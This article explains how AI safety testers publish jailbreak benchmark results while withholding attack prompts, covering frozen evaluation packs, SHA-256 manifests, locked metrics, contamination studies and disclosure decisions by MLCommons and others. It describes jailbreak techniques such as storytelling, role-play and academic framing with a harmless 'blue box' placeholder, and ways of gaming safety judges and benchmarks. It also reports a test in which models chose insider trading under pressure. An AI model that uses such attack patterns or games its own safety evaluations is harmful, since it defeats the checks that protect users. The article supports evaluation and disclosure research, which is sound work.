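# Publishing AI safety test results without the attack data: frozen evaluation packs, locked metrics and what others can verify

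## What a frozen evaluation pack is and why attack data are withheld

An AI safety test measures how often an AI system produces harmful output when someone asks for it, either directly or through a trick. In most sciences, researchers who want others to trust a measurement publish their materials with the result, but safety testers often withhold some of theirs. Attackers could use a prompt that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon, and testing with a prompt reveals little once developers have trained their models on it. Testers commonly compromise by fixing the test set before the run, publishing the scores with a record of what produced them, and keeping the prompts private.

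A frozen evaluation pack is a test set, scoring code and configuration that the testers fix before the reported run and identify by a version number and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes). The pack may be public or private. Locked reporting means publishing results under metrics, exclusions and analysis rules fixed in advance, without releasing the prompts used to produce them. Neither term is settled, and people who do much the same thing write about private test sets, sequestered data, release boundaries or risk-calibrated disclosure.

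### One test from start to finish

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent test of this kind. MLCommons is a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards. The benchmark starts from 264 harmful requests in eleven hazard categories, including violent crime and privacy, and tests them on eight models whose weights anyone can download.

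Suppose, as a placeholder for a real harm, that opening a blue box is dangerous and no model should help with it. The tester begins with a seed prompt, which states the harmful request in plain words: "Explain how to open the blue box." The tester sends it to the system under test, which is the model or product being evaluated, and the system refuses. The tester then transforms the seed into an attack prompt, which has the same aim but a different form. It might ask for a short story in which a retired locksmith teaches an apprentice to open the blue box. Prompts, templates and scenarios of this sort make up the attack corpus. This time the system complies by writing a story in which the locksmith warns that nobody should ever open the box and then lists the steps.

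A judge, which can be a person, program or model, labels each response as safe or unsafe. MLCommons uses a group of language models that work in stages. They check for a refusal, decode the response if it is enciphered or otherwise disguised, and then give two scores from 0 to 2. The first rates how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second how far it helps someone carry it out. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. In the other two, only the second score counts. The locksmith's warning keeps the first score low, but the list of steps earns a 2 on the second, so the response is labelled "unsafe". Judges often mislabel jailbreak responses. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violations.

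The attack success rate is the share of responses to attack prompts that the judge labels unsafe. If 30 of 200 responses get that label, the rate is 15%. The rate means little alone because some systems also answer the plain request, so MLCommons sends every seed in both forms. Across the eight systems, the unsafe share rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, although three systems had a lower unsafe share under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the system may have failed to understand the disguised request or recognised the trick, or that the judge may have failed to understand the disguised answer. Readers would need the prompts and responses to tell which explanation is right, because the percentages fit all three.

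### The parts of a pack

Each step of such a test leaves something on file, or should. A complete pack holds:

- the prompts, both seeds and attack versions, with a record of which attack went with which seed;
- the transformation code, including the templates that turn a seed into an attack;
- the model settings, such as the exact model version, any standing instructions, and the sampling parameters that control how much chance enters the choice of words;
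- the responses, word for word;
- the judge, which for a model means its version, instructions and thresholds, and for people the guidelines they worked from;
- the labels, one for each response;
- the analysis code that turns labels into rates;
- the summary figures.

A machine-readable manifest lists every file, version, setting and hash in the pack. Responses, labels and summary figures do not exist until the run, so the tester adds and freezes them afterwards.

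Some teams publish almost all of their evaluation pack. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes SimpleAudit, a safety-testing tool that stores the model identifiers, provider settings, sampling parameters, scenario pack version, scoring rubric, transcript, verdict and score for each run. The raw records are online and are enough to regenerate every reported result. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues publish only part of theirs. Their Chinese-language benchmark, C-SafeQA, has 538 base queries and 8,877 attack versions made with 21 transformations. They publish all the prompts and the responses of four models, 37,660 records in total, with labels and the outputs of seven automated judges. They withhold the templates and generators that made the attacks, the code that sent the prompts to the models, and the instructions for the models that helped set the reference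 labels.

Freezing an evaluation pack fixes its contents, so a tester who drops ten awkward prompts after seeing the results ends up with a different file and a different hash. Locking the metric fixes how the score is calculated, which can matter just as much. One of the C-SafeQA transformations asks the model to answer in code, and of the 2,152 responses to it, 1,750 are labelled safe, 187 unsafe and 215 disputed. Yang and colleagues exclude the disputed responses, which gives an unsafe rate of 9.7%. Counting them as unsafe would have given 18.7% from the same prompts, responses and labels. A tester who could choose the rule after the run could therefore choose which rate to report.

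The system under test is harder to keep fixed. A pack can record a commercial model's name and settings, but the provider may change what runs under that name.

### Misuse and contamination

The first reason for withholding attack data is that attackers could use it. A working attack prompt saves them effort, and a reusable template saves more. Maple and colleagues therefore distinguish information that only documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

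The second is contamination, which happens when test material enters a model's training and the model's score no longer measures what the testers intended. Publishing the material can cause this. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a model through its provider's interface can also cause it, because the provider receives the full text of every prompt and may log it.

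These reasons are separate and can justify different releases. A set of arithmetic puzzles is open to contamination but useless to an attacker, so its owner can publish it as soon as the test is retired. A jailbreak template that still works on downloadable models, which nobody can patch centrally, remains dangerous after the test is retired. The C-SafeQA release mainly guards against misuse. Withholding the generators makes it harder to turn the benchmark into an attack tool, but any developer can train on the published prompts. MLCommons is concerned about both contamination and misuse. It keeps its attack prompts private, and it tested only open-weight models partly because it could then control who retained the prompts. It also withholds the instructions and component models of its judge, which would be of little help to an attacker but could let developers tune their systems to score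 well with the judge.

### Four kinds of check

What an outsider can verify depends on which parts of the pack they can access. In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 100 attack prompts to one model, once each. The judge labels 23 responses unsafe, 74 safe and 3 disputed. A rule fixed in advance excludes disputed cases, so the published attack success rate is 23 out of 97, or 23.7%.

Recomputation means deriving the published figures again from released results. Here it requires only the 100 labels and the counting rule, not the prompts, responses or model. It would expose a division error or an undisclosed change of denominator, but it cannot show whether the labels are right. Rahman (2026) set up a release of this kind in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, which is a study of a multi-step language-model system rather than a safety test. Outsiders can verify the counts,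 tables and statistical intervals, including the count of seven model calls out of 720 that left no usable record. They cannot replay any of the calls because the package does not include the raw prompts and responses.

A rerun means sending the same prompts to the same system again under the same settings. It requires the 100 prompts, the settings, the judge and a system that is still available. Most models' output depends partly on chance, so a rerun might give 21 unsafe responses or 26 without anyone having made an error. C-SafeQA presents its release as a basis for recomputation, but an outsider could also attempt a rerun, because the prompts are public and the paper lists the sampling settings. They would not have the original request files. The scripts also let anyone run the seven judges again on the stored responses without access to the models that produced them.

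Replication means testing the same claim with new data, a new run or a new team. Suppose the claim is that storytelling attacks succeed against this model about a quarter of the time. Another team can test it with 100 story prompts of its own. It needs no files from the pack, only a good account of how the first team built its prompts and what it counted as unsafe. If the second team finds a success rate of 9%, the cause may be weaker prompts, a stricter judge or a mistake in the original, and it will be hard to tell which without the first team's data.

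In an audit, someone independent inspects the underlying material to see whether the published results describe what took place. The auditor needs the prompts, responses, labels, judge and records of the run. Suppose an auditor reads the 23 unsafe responses and finds that four are refusals that quote the request. The corrected rate is 19 out of 97, or 19.6%, but recomputation would only have confirmed the original 23.7%. The word "audit" has other uses in this literature. Rahman notes that research on algorithmic audits deals with documentation, accountability and governance across an organisation, whereas the "audit" in the experiment itself is one automated step. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, the "auditor" is a model that takes part in the test.

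"Reproducibility" is more ambiguous, because writers use it for several of these checks. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines reproducibility as an independent group obtaining the same result with the author's own artifacts, and replicability as the same with artifacts the group developed itself. Recomputation and rerun can both count as reproducibility under that definition, although a release without prompts allows only recomputation. ACM used the two terms the other way round until 2020, when *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced the swap. Neither term fits work with commercial models well. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) places attempts to repeat such studies in a "grey area", because the models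 change and the released materials are imperfect, and then uses the two terms interchangeably.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) draws a more useful distinction between reproducing results and replicating them. This is a study of health chatbots, not a safety test, but the researchers faced the same difficulty with commercial models. They froze the prompts, outputs and hashes, and for reproducibility they provide a workflow that recalculates their tables offline. They treat a new call to a live model as a replication attempt, because the provider may have changed its infrastructure or the model behind the name. If nothing has changed, the new call is a rerun, but an outsider usually can't know that, so "replication attempt" is the safer label.

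A release is easier to judge when its makers say what each part lets others check. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of 9,740 entries for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, does this for its frozen snapshot. For example, outsiders can use its hashes and identity records to verify duplicates and exclusions without running any add-ons.

The table below does the same for three types of release. A full release makes the whole pack public. A locked release includes the figures, rules and manifest, and sometimes the individual labels, but no prompts. Controlled access lets approved people work with the withheld material under set conditions, sometimes inside a secure enclave (a hardware-protected computing environment). Testers can combine the last two, as MLCommons does. Its public results include no individual labels, so an outsider can do little more than confirm that the eleven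 hazard rates average to the overall rate, which they do. Authorised auditors and researchers can access the full evidence, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations.

| Check | Full release | Locked release | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Anyone can do it, starting from the raw responses and labels | Anyone can do it if the individual labels are public; with summary figures alone, only the totals are open to checking | Approved people can do it from the raw records |
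| Rerun | Anyone can do it while the same system remains available | Outsiders cannot do it, because they lack the prompts | Approved people can do it if the conditions allow new runs and the same system remains available |
| Replication | Anyone can do it, and can compare new prompts with the old ones | Anyone can try with new prompts, but will struggle to explain a different result | Approved people can do it, and can check how closely new prompts match the old ones |
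| Audit | Anyone can inspect the whole pack | Outsiders can inspect only the published parts, not the prompts | Approved people can inspect what the conditions cover; everyone else relies on their findings |

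## Deciding which parts to publish

Each part of a pack needs its own decision, because some parts, such as a storytelling template, could help someone misuse a model, while others, such as a list of sampling settings, could not. MLCommons, for example, made these decisions for its jailbreak benchmark and explained them publicly.

### The MLCommons decisions

For each of its eight systems, MLCommons published an overall grade and a resilience gap, which is how far the share of safe responses falls when attacks replace plain requests. It published results for each hazard and each category of attack only as figures pooled across all eight systems. The taxonomy of attacks and the judge's stages, scoring rubric and error rates are also public.

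Maple and colleagues withheld:

- the names of the specific attacks in each category, and the record of which attack went with which seed;
- the transformed prompts;
- the code that produced them;
- the judge's component models, instructions and thresholds;
- each system's results by hazard and by attack category.

The per-system results contain no attack data, but they could still help someone misuse a model. If they showed that one downloadable model answered requests about weapons far more often than the other seven, someone looking for that kind of help would know which model to download.

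Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because testers can't recall a published result but can release a withheld one later. They also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not by the harm they thought typical. For example, most people who download a prompt about weapons will do nothing with it, but the worst realistic outcome is a catastrophe.

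For each hazard, they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it was reversible, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. They also asked whether the content had a lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or something else. A person who wants to assault a neighbour doesn't need instructions, so a model's answer changes little. Someone who wants to build a weapon that kills indiscriminately may have the money and the intent but not the knowledge, in which case the answer could enable them to build it.

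Two hazards received the closest scrutiny, and the decisions about them differed. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. Child sexual exploitation is the only hazard whose content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual systems would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

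That advice pointed out the benefit of publishing, which the list of questions leaves out. Almost all of the questions are about harm, and a tester who asked only about the worst case would withhold nearly everything. MLCommons got the advice by consulting people outside the project. Before publication, it sent preliminary results and its proposed approach to working group members and external experts, and child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed its treatment of that category.

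At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons adopted a further condition that it will publish sensitive per-system results only with margins of error. Version 1.0 cannot meet this condition, so MLCommons withheld per-system results for every hazard, including the mild ones. One reason is that the test has only 24 seeds per hazard. If a system gives 3 unsafe responses to 24 plain requests, its rate is 12.5%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to 31%. Even that interval would be too narrow, because it covers only sampling error and not the judge's frequent mistakes. MLCommons did publish the pooled hazard rates, which come from the same judge, without margins of error. Pooling gives eight times as many responses but does not correct for a judge that errs in the same direction for every system.

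### What attackers would gain from the prompts

MLCommons took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and its seed prompts from a public set of about 12,000. A determined attacker could collect the same material, so it isn't clear how much harm publishing the finished prompts would add.

Publishing the attack data would, among other things, give attackers prompts that have already been tested. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the success rates that the original papers reported for some attacks. Several attacks are years old, and newer models may resist them better. Others work well on the model family they were optimised for but poorly on other models. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success, so a high published rate may only mean that the model did not refuse. An attacker relying on this literature would spend much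 of their time trying attacks that no longer work.

MLCommons had already tuned the attacks and screened the prompts. For each attack, it listed the documented settings, tried a range of them on about 15 development prompts against three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. It replaced any attack prompt in which the transformation had failed. It also screened the seed prompts by sending the public prompts to 12 systems and keeping those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely, and two reviewers then chose 24 from the top 75 for each hazard, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform. The result is a tested shortlist, and adding a record of which attack worked on which model would also make it a ranking.

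But attackers can already find rankings of this kind. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 studies of prompt security and releases 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. It also releases the results, settings, responses and labels from its own tests, which covered 20 attacks, 11 models and nine defences, so anyone can see which attacks work on which models. The MLCommons prompts would extend that knowledge to a different group of systems, but attackers would gain less from them than if nothing else were public.

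Neither team measured how much a curated set helps an attacker, so the size of the extra harm is a matter of judgement. It is probably greatest when attackers lack the skill to do the testing themselves, and for hazards where information is the main obstacle. If MLCommons released only its attack prompts for milder hazards, such as defamation, it would still reveal templates that could be reused for worse ones. For example, anyone who has the story about the locksmith and the blue box can replace the blue box with something more dangerous.

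### How publication changes scores

The contamination argument is easier to test, because researchers can train a model on a benchmark and measure how its score changes. The effect depends on how often the benchmark appears in training and at what stage.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch. The training text contained from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum.

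The models had memorised the solutions, not learned any mathematics. At every level of contamination, scores fell back to those of an uncontaminated model when the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect, because the copies then made up a smaller share of the training data. These results suggest that a single leaked copy would have little effect on a score of this kind. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest model in the experiment was tiny by commercial standards.

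Far fewer copies are enough to raise a model's scores when they are added late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished its main training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. A developer who wants to cheat can therefore do so with little extra training. A version fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples, without the benchmark copies, still did better, averaging 61.18%.

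Both experiments used tests with correct answers that a model can memorise. Jailbreak benchmarks usually publish prompts without ideal responses, so a model trained on them has no refusals to copy unless its developer supplies them. Applying these numbers to safety tests is therefore risky, and the direct evidence on safety is weaker.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach the main model. The guardrail that performed best overall classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts created for the study. Young suggests contamination as a cause, meaning that the guardrail may have been trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts also differ in kind, since more than half present a harmful request as research or corporate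 work. Such requests could be harder to recognise even for a guardrail that had not been trained on any of the public prompts. Another guardrail's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. To isolate the effect of contamination, a researcher would need unpublished prompts that otherwise match the public ones.

*GuardNet* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that one widely used detector scored perfectly on a benchmark that overlaps with public data but caught essentially none of the harmful examples in a second benchmark. Memorisation would explain this, but so would a difference between the benchmarks.

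Contamination might also make a model look less safe than it is. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a study by the Aithos Foundation, starts from a well-known 2024 prompt in which a model acting under pressure can choose to trade on inside information. The researchers wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, of which 50 were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each variant 100 times on each model and counted how often the model went along with the trade.

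Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 failed in more than 85% of runs on the exact published prompt but in only 1% on the much shorter versions. Qwen 3 failed in 0% of runs on much shorter versions and about 30% on slightly shorter ones. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026) interprets the Llama and Qwen results as a blind spot that forms when a widely circulated prompt enters training data.

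The study's design cannot establish that. The researchers had no way to check whether the prompt was in any model's training data, and its creators had included a marker string meant to keep it out. There is also a simpler explanation. The original prompt became well known because it got GPT-4 to misbehave, and a much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure that made it work. A useful comparison would be an unpublished scenario with the same length and pressure. The researchers leave the cause open, but their study does show that a result from one famous prompt can be badly unrepresentative.

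McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to rate the longevity of 26 benchmarks, or how well they hold up over time, on a scale from 0 to 100. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark from which the jailbreak test grew, scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28, and 20 of them scored 11 or less.

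These scores are expert ratings of precautions, not measurements of decay, so they are weaker evidence for privacy than they appear. The researchers assign 0.8 points of risk to a benchmark that developers can run as often as they like. Restricting those runs removes about 0.6 of those points, whether or not anyone would have abused them. Private benchmarks therefore score well partly because they are private. The researchers also compared the ratings with actual progress on seven benchmarks. Models improved most slowly on the private ARC-AGI test, but the researchers call the sample far too small for conclusions. They also had a stake in the result, since at least one of them helped create AILuminate, and McGregor co-wrote the MLCommons jailbreak report.

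### The case for releasing everything

Open release was normal before these worries grew. In 2024, JailbreakBench published its harmful requests, attack prompts and evaluation settings, and Maple and colleagues note that submissions to it had to include open attack data. This let other researchers compare a new attack or defence with earlier ones without rebuilding everything. Researchers still use the benchmark for this purpose. Young took 200 of his prompts from it, and *GuardNet* uses the JailbreakBench set of harmful and harmless requests as its second benchmark.

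Hong and colleagues give a more specific reason for openness. They argue that an attack's success rate depends on the model, the defence, the sample of prompts, the judge and the settings of each, as well as on the attack itself. Two papers can report different rates for an attack with the same name because they used different helper models to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues therefore released a record of every test, so readers can check that two results differ in only one respect. They also want future releases to include failed attempts, which can show where an attack stops working.

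In the paper's own data, one judge scored the same saved responses twice. It called 83% to 94% of them harmful when it saw the attack prompt, but only 3% to 18% when it saw the original request. A reader with only the headline rate would not know that there was a choice about which prompt to show the judge.

Before rejecting full transparency, Truong and colleagues also set out the argument that hidden material gives power to whoever has access to it and makes bias harder for outsiders to notice. This concern applies to MLCommons because its members include companies that build AI models, a Google DeepMind employee co-wrote the report, and two of the eight systems are Google's. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone tuned a model for the test, but the public has no way to check. Advocates of openness would rather publish everything and continually add new material to deal with contamination.

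That approach works well for a test of mathematics or general knowledge, where a leaked question can be replaced with a new one. It works less well for jailbreaks, because new prompts protect the score but leave the old ones available to attackers. Hong and colleagues partly avoid this objection, since their corpus mostly gathers prompts that others had already released. Gathering them still saves an attacker some effort, and the corpus also marks which prompts use an evasion technique. But once such a corpus exists, another tester achieves less by withholding similar prompts.

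### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the test material, which includes the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching responses to answers and the method for combining scores. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

Their argument for private content comes from economic models of incentives. In these models, the benchmark's creator first chooses a test, and the developer then decides where to direct its effort. Suppose the developer can either make its model safer in general or train it to refuse the 200 attack prompts in the test. Training on the prompts is the easier way to get a good score if they are public. But if they are hidden and change between runs, the developer can't know which ones to train on, so making the model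 safer in general becomes the better use of its effort.

Truong and colleagues cite two more precise results. In a model by Braverman and Garg, the best balance between an accurate score and the effort people waste on influencing it requires some randomness in the evaluation. Ederer and colleagues studied an evaluator that hides how much each measure counts. If the evaluator announces only that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, a risk-averse developer has to work on all the measures, not just the ones it finds easy. This can beat any fully open scheme, but only when the developer is risk-averse and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

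Frozen packs fit this theory imperfectly. A hidden pack is unpredictable on its first run, but every later run reuses the same prompts, and a developer whose own servers receive them can learn what they are. Truong and colleagues therefore want private content to change over time. The theory also assumes that developers respond to a known test mostly by gaming it. If they mostly make real improvements, publishing the test can be better. Safety tests blur this distinction, because a developer that trains its model to refuse a published jailbreak has gamed the benchmark but has also protected its users from that jailbreak.

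The proposal has precedents outside AI, such as the SAT, an American university admissions test. The College Board supervises test-takers and keeps current questions confidential, but it publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Universities can therefore judge the exam without seeing the current questions. Truong and colleagues point out that the comparison understates the risk for AI, because a student remembers a few questions at most, while a model's provider may log them all.

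Face recognition testing is a closer match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit, using images the companies never see. It often keeps the images secret even after the test, and it publishes detailed reports on accuracy, errors and demographic bias. Because NIST runs the algorithms itself, it doesn't have to give developers the test data. MLCommons gets some of the same protection by testing only models with downloadable weights, an option that testers of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

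Both precedents also depend on trust in the institution. NIST has no product in the market, but many AI testers do. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. Its test tasks could resemble the data it sells, and its clients' models would then score well even if no one leaked a question.

The proposal is unclear about whether scoring rules should be public. Its definitions count the matching rule and the method for combining scores as content, which should stay private, but its recommendations ask testers to publish their scoring methods. For locked reporting, the rules must be public, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the tester changed them after seeing the results. One option is to publish only part of the scoring method, as MLCommons does. It publishes the rule that turns a response's two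 scores into a verdict, but hides the models and thresholds that produce those scores.

### Templates in place of prompts

A tester can also publish a harmless version of the withheld material. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tested whether five commercial systems would reveal dangerous biomedical information. It presented each of 24 scenarios in four ways: as a role-play, as academic work, as historical research and as a series of smaller questions. Five wordings of each made 480 prompts. It graded responses on four levels, from a refusal (level 0) to a complete and usable procedure (level 3).

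The release plan replaces the dangerous details with placeholders. For example, the published academic template is a request to describe a "restricted objective" for some type of scholarly document, with the actual objective withheld. Each prompt keeps an identifier for its risk domain, scenario, presentation and wording, so outsiders can see which 20 prompts share a scenario and are therefore not independent evidence. The complete prompts will be available only through controlled access.

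C-SafeQA, the Chinese-language benchmark, does the opposite, publishing its finished prompts and withholding its templates. Each choice makes sense if the withheld part is the more dangerous one. In BioDisclose, the biomedical details are more dangerous than the idea of pretending to write a dissertation.

But the placeholders protect less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues designed their test around an attacker who knows enough science to write plausible biomedical requests, and that person can fill in the blanks. Readers also now know that the academic presentation was the most effective on average. Sanitised templates mainly keep the material from people who lack the knowledge to complete them. They give researchers enough to build a similar test, but not enough to confirm that the original prompts matched their descriptions.

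The plan also differs from the MLCommons policy on results. Zhu and colleagues name each system and discuss its performance by risk domain, including the system that gave detailed information in 83.8% of cases in one domain. Each domain has only four scenarios. MLCommons would withhold such a result until it could give a margin of error, and it does not expect ever to publish one for weapons. There is no shared standard for deciding which approach is right.

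### The rest of the pack

The three releases differ on almost every part of the pack:

| Part | Maple and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues (planned) | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed requests | Chosen from a public set | Sanitised descriptions public | Public |
| Attack prompts | Withheld | Redacted versions public | 445,752 collected prompts public |
| Transformation code or templates | Withheld | Templates public, with placeholders | Public, in an open-source platform |
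| Model settings | System names public; full settings kept on record | Main settings public; detailed logs restricted | Public |
| Responses | Withheld | Public, redacted or withheld, depending on severity | Public |
| Judge | Rubric, stages and error rates public; models, instructions and thresholds withheld | Rubric and code public | Configuration public |
| Individual labels | Withheld | Public | Public |
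| Results for named systems | Overall only | Overall, by presentation and by risk domain | By attack and by defence |

The judge matters more to developers than to attackers. McGregor and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit it by putting a copy inside its own product and blocking every response that the judge would call unsafe. The product would then get a perfect score but still let through every harmful response the judge misses. This matters most when companies use the score to sell their products, so a commercial benchmark has more reason to hide its judge than an academic one. However, outsiders can't look for mistakes in a hidden judge, so a tester who withholds one should at least publish its error rates, as MLCommons did.

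Testers need to sort the model's responses by content. Zhu and colleagues plan to share refusals and general explanations after a routine check, remove specific quantities and steps from more detailed responses, and withhold complete procedures. Testers also need to check whether a response reveals the attack. For example, if the model replies with a story about a locksmith and an apprentice, most readers can guess what the prompt looked like.

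A column of "safe" and "unsafe" labels contains nothing that an attacker could use as a prompt, and Zhu and colleagues say they can release their labels separately from the text. But labels can reveal results that the tester meant to withhold. If MLCommons published every label with its system and hazard, anyone could calculate each system's weapons results in a few minutes. Removing the hazard column would prevent this, but readers could then check only the overall rates, not the rates for each hazard.

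## Freezing the test set with manifests and hashes

A tester needs to freeze the whole pack before the run, including any parts they keep secret, and can do this with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, which is always the same for the same file. No one has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and there is no practical way to calculate a file from its hash. A tester can therefore publish the hash of a secret file now and later show the file to someone, who can check that it hasn't changed.

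Some hash functions are unsafe for this. Researchers broke MD5, an older one, in 2004. A dishonest tester could now use it to prepare a hard test and an easy test with the same hash, and later present whichever suited them.

### The procedure

The tester first sets the byte format, because a hash depends on the bytes in a file, not on how the text looks on screen. Windows and Unix programs end lines with different characters, some editors add an invisible byte order mark at the start of a file, and others leave spaces at the ends of lines. Two colleagues with the same 264 prompts can therefore get different hashes. A short rule prevents most of these mismatches, for example by requiring UTF-8 encoding without a byte order mark, Unix line endings and one line break at the end of the file.

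Formatting differences can hide duplicates. For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 8,414 malicious add-ons for AI agents from 11 public sources and hashed each one. Removing exact copies left 7,562. They then tidied each text by making line endings uniform, removing trailing spaces and shortening long runs of blank lines, and hashed it again. This exposed another 23 duplicates, leaving 7,539. The overall effect was small, but the number of matches found between two of the sources rose from 69 to 90. A tester checking whether private prompts also appear in public data should compare hashes of the tidied texts.

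A hash of the tidied text can't replace a hash of the exact text, though, because only the exact hash identifies what the model received. Some jailbreaks depend on odd spacing or unusual characters, and a model may answer differently if a prompt gains a space. Wang and colleagues keep the two hashes in separate fields, and a tester can do the same.

Next, the tester gives each prompt a permanent identifier and never reuses it, even if they later delete the prompt. A descriptive identifier such as `weapons-07-story` can reveal what the tester wants to hide, in this case both the hazard and the attack. A neutral identifier such as `BB-0137` avoids this, and the tester keeps a private table of what each one means.

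The tester then hashes each file separately, so that a changed hash shows which file changed. A single hash for the whole pack would show only that something had changed. With separate hashes, the tester can also let someone check one file, such as the scoring code, without showing them the others.

Some parts of the test lie outside the pack, so the tester records their versions. A model's name is rarely enough, because it does not distinguish the full weights from a compressed copy. This is true of the names Maple and colleagues list publicly, such as Gemma 4 31B Instruct and Kimi K2.6. If the weights are downloadable, the tester can hash them. For a commercial model, the tester can only record the provider's version name, the settings and the dates of the run. The tester also needs the same details for the judge, and the exact revision of the code and any public data used.

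All of this goes into the manifest, which the tester hashes last. The manifest contains the hash of every file, so its own hash covers the whole pack. If someone changes one prompt, the hash of the prompt file changes, which changes the manifest and its hash. A manifest can't contain its own hash, so the tester has to record that hash somewhere else.

Before the run, the tester sends the manifest's hash to an outside timestamping service or registry. A timestamping service receives only the hash, adds the time, signs both and returns a receipt that anyone can check. A registry keeps a public, dated entry, usually under the tester's name. A commit in the tester's own code repository is weaker evidence because the tester's computer sets its date.

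### A sample manifest

Here is an invented manifest for a test based on the blue box, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "pack": "blue-box-attacks",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "frozen_at": "2026-12-01T09:12:00Z",
  "hash_function": "SHA-256",
  "byte_format": "UTF-8, no marker, Unix line endings",
  "item_count": 264,
  "files": {
    "prompts.jsonl": "5c1e...09a7",
    "counting-rules.txt": "91ab...7704",
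    "judge-instructions.txt": "d03f...1be2"
  },
  "system": {
    "name": "example-model-8b",
    "weights": "77c0...e51d",
    "temperature": 0,
    "max_tokens": 2048
  },
  "judge": {
    "name": "example-judge-3",
    "weights": "08fa...3c6b"
  },
  "code": {
    "commit": "b41d...92fe",
    "uncommitted_changes": false
  },
  "data": {
    "seed_pool": "public-requests",
    "revision": "3e9c...d810"
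  },
  "environment": {
    "python": "3.13.1",
    "container": "a6d2...40cc"
  }
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `pack`, `version` | Together they name the test that a result came from. Any change to a file requires a new version number. |
| `frozen_at` | This is the tester's own claim about the time. The outside timestamp is the evidence for it. |
| `hash_function`, `byte_format` | Someone who receives the files needs both to get the same hashes. |
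| `item_count` | Readers can compare this number with the total in the published results and ask about any missing prompts. |
| `files` | Each file has its own hash. The counting rules are here because the tester fixes the metrics in advance too. |
| `system` | The hash of the weights identifies the exact copy of the model. The settings limit the length of its responses and how far chance affects them. |
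| `judge` | A new version of the judge can change the labels even if every response stays the same. |
| `code` | The commit identifies a saved state of the code. The second entry confirms that nobody had edited the code since saving it. |
| `data` | Public datasets change, so the tester records which revision the seeds came from. |
| `environment` | These entries identify the programming language and the container, a packaged copy of the software that the test runs in. |

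*Manifest schema*, a documentation page from one model-evaluation project, describes a similar list of fields. It adds a flag for each outside scoring model used for comparison. The flag records whether the model's training data is known to be separate from the test set, whether it may overlap, or whether the vendor keeps that data secret.

The project's manifest records a finished run rather than freezing the test set beforehand. Its time field shows when the run ended, and its data hashes cover outputs such as predictions and metrics. A tester needs records from both before and after the run. The simplest way is to write one manifest before the run and a second afterwards that lists the responses, labels and summary figures and includes the first manifest's hash. Anyone with the second manifest can then tell which frozen pack the results are supposed to come from.

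### What a matching hash proves

Someone who hashes a file and gets the published value knows they have the same bytes as the tester. The match doesn't show that the file is a good test, because a pack full of duplicate prompts and broken attacks would also match its published hashes.

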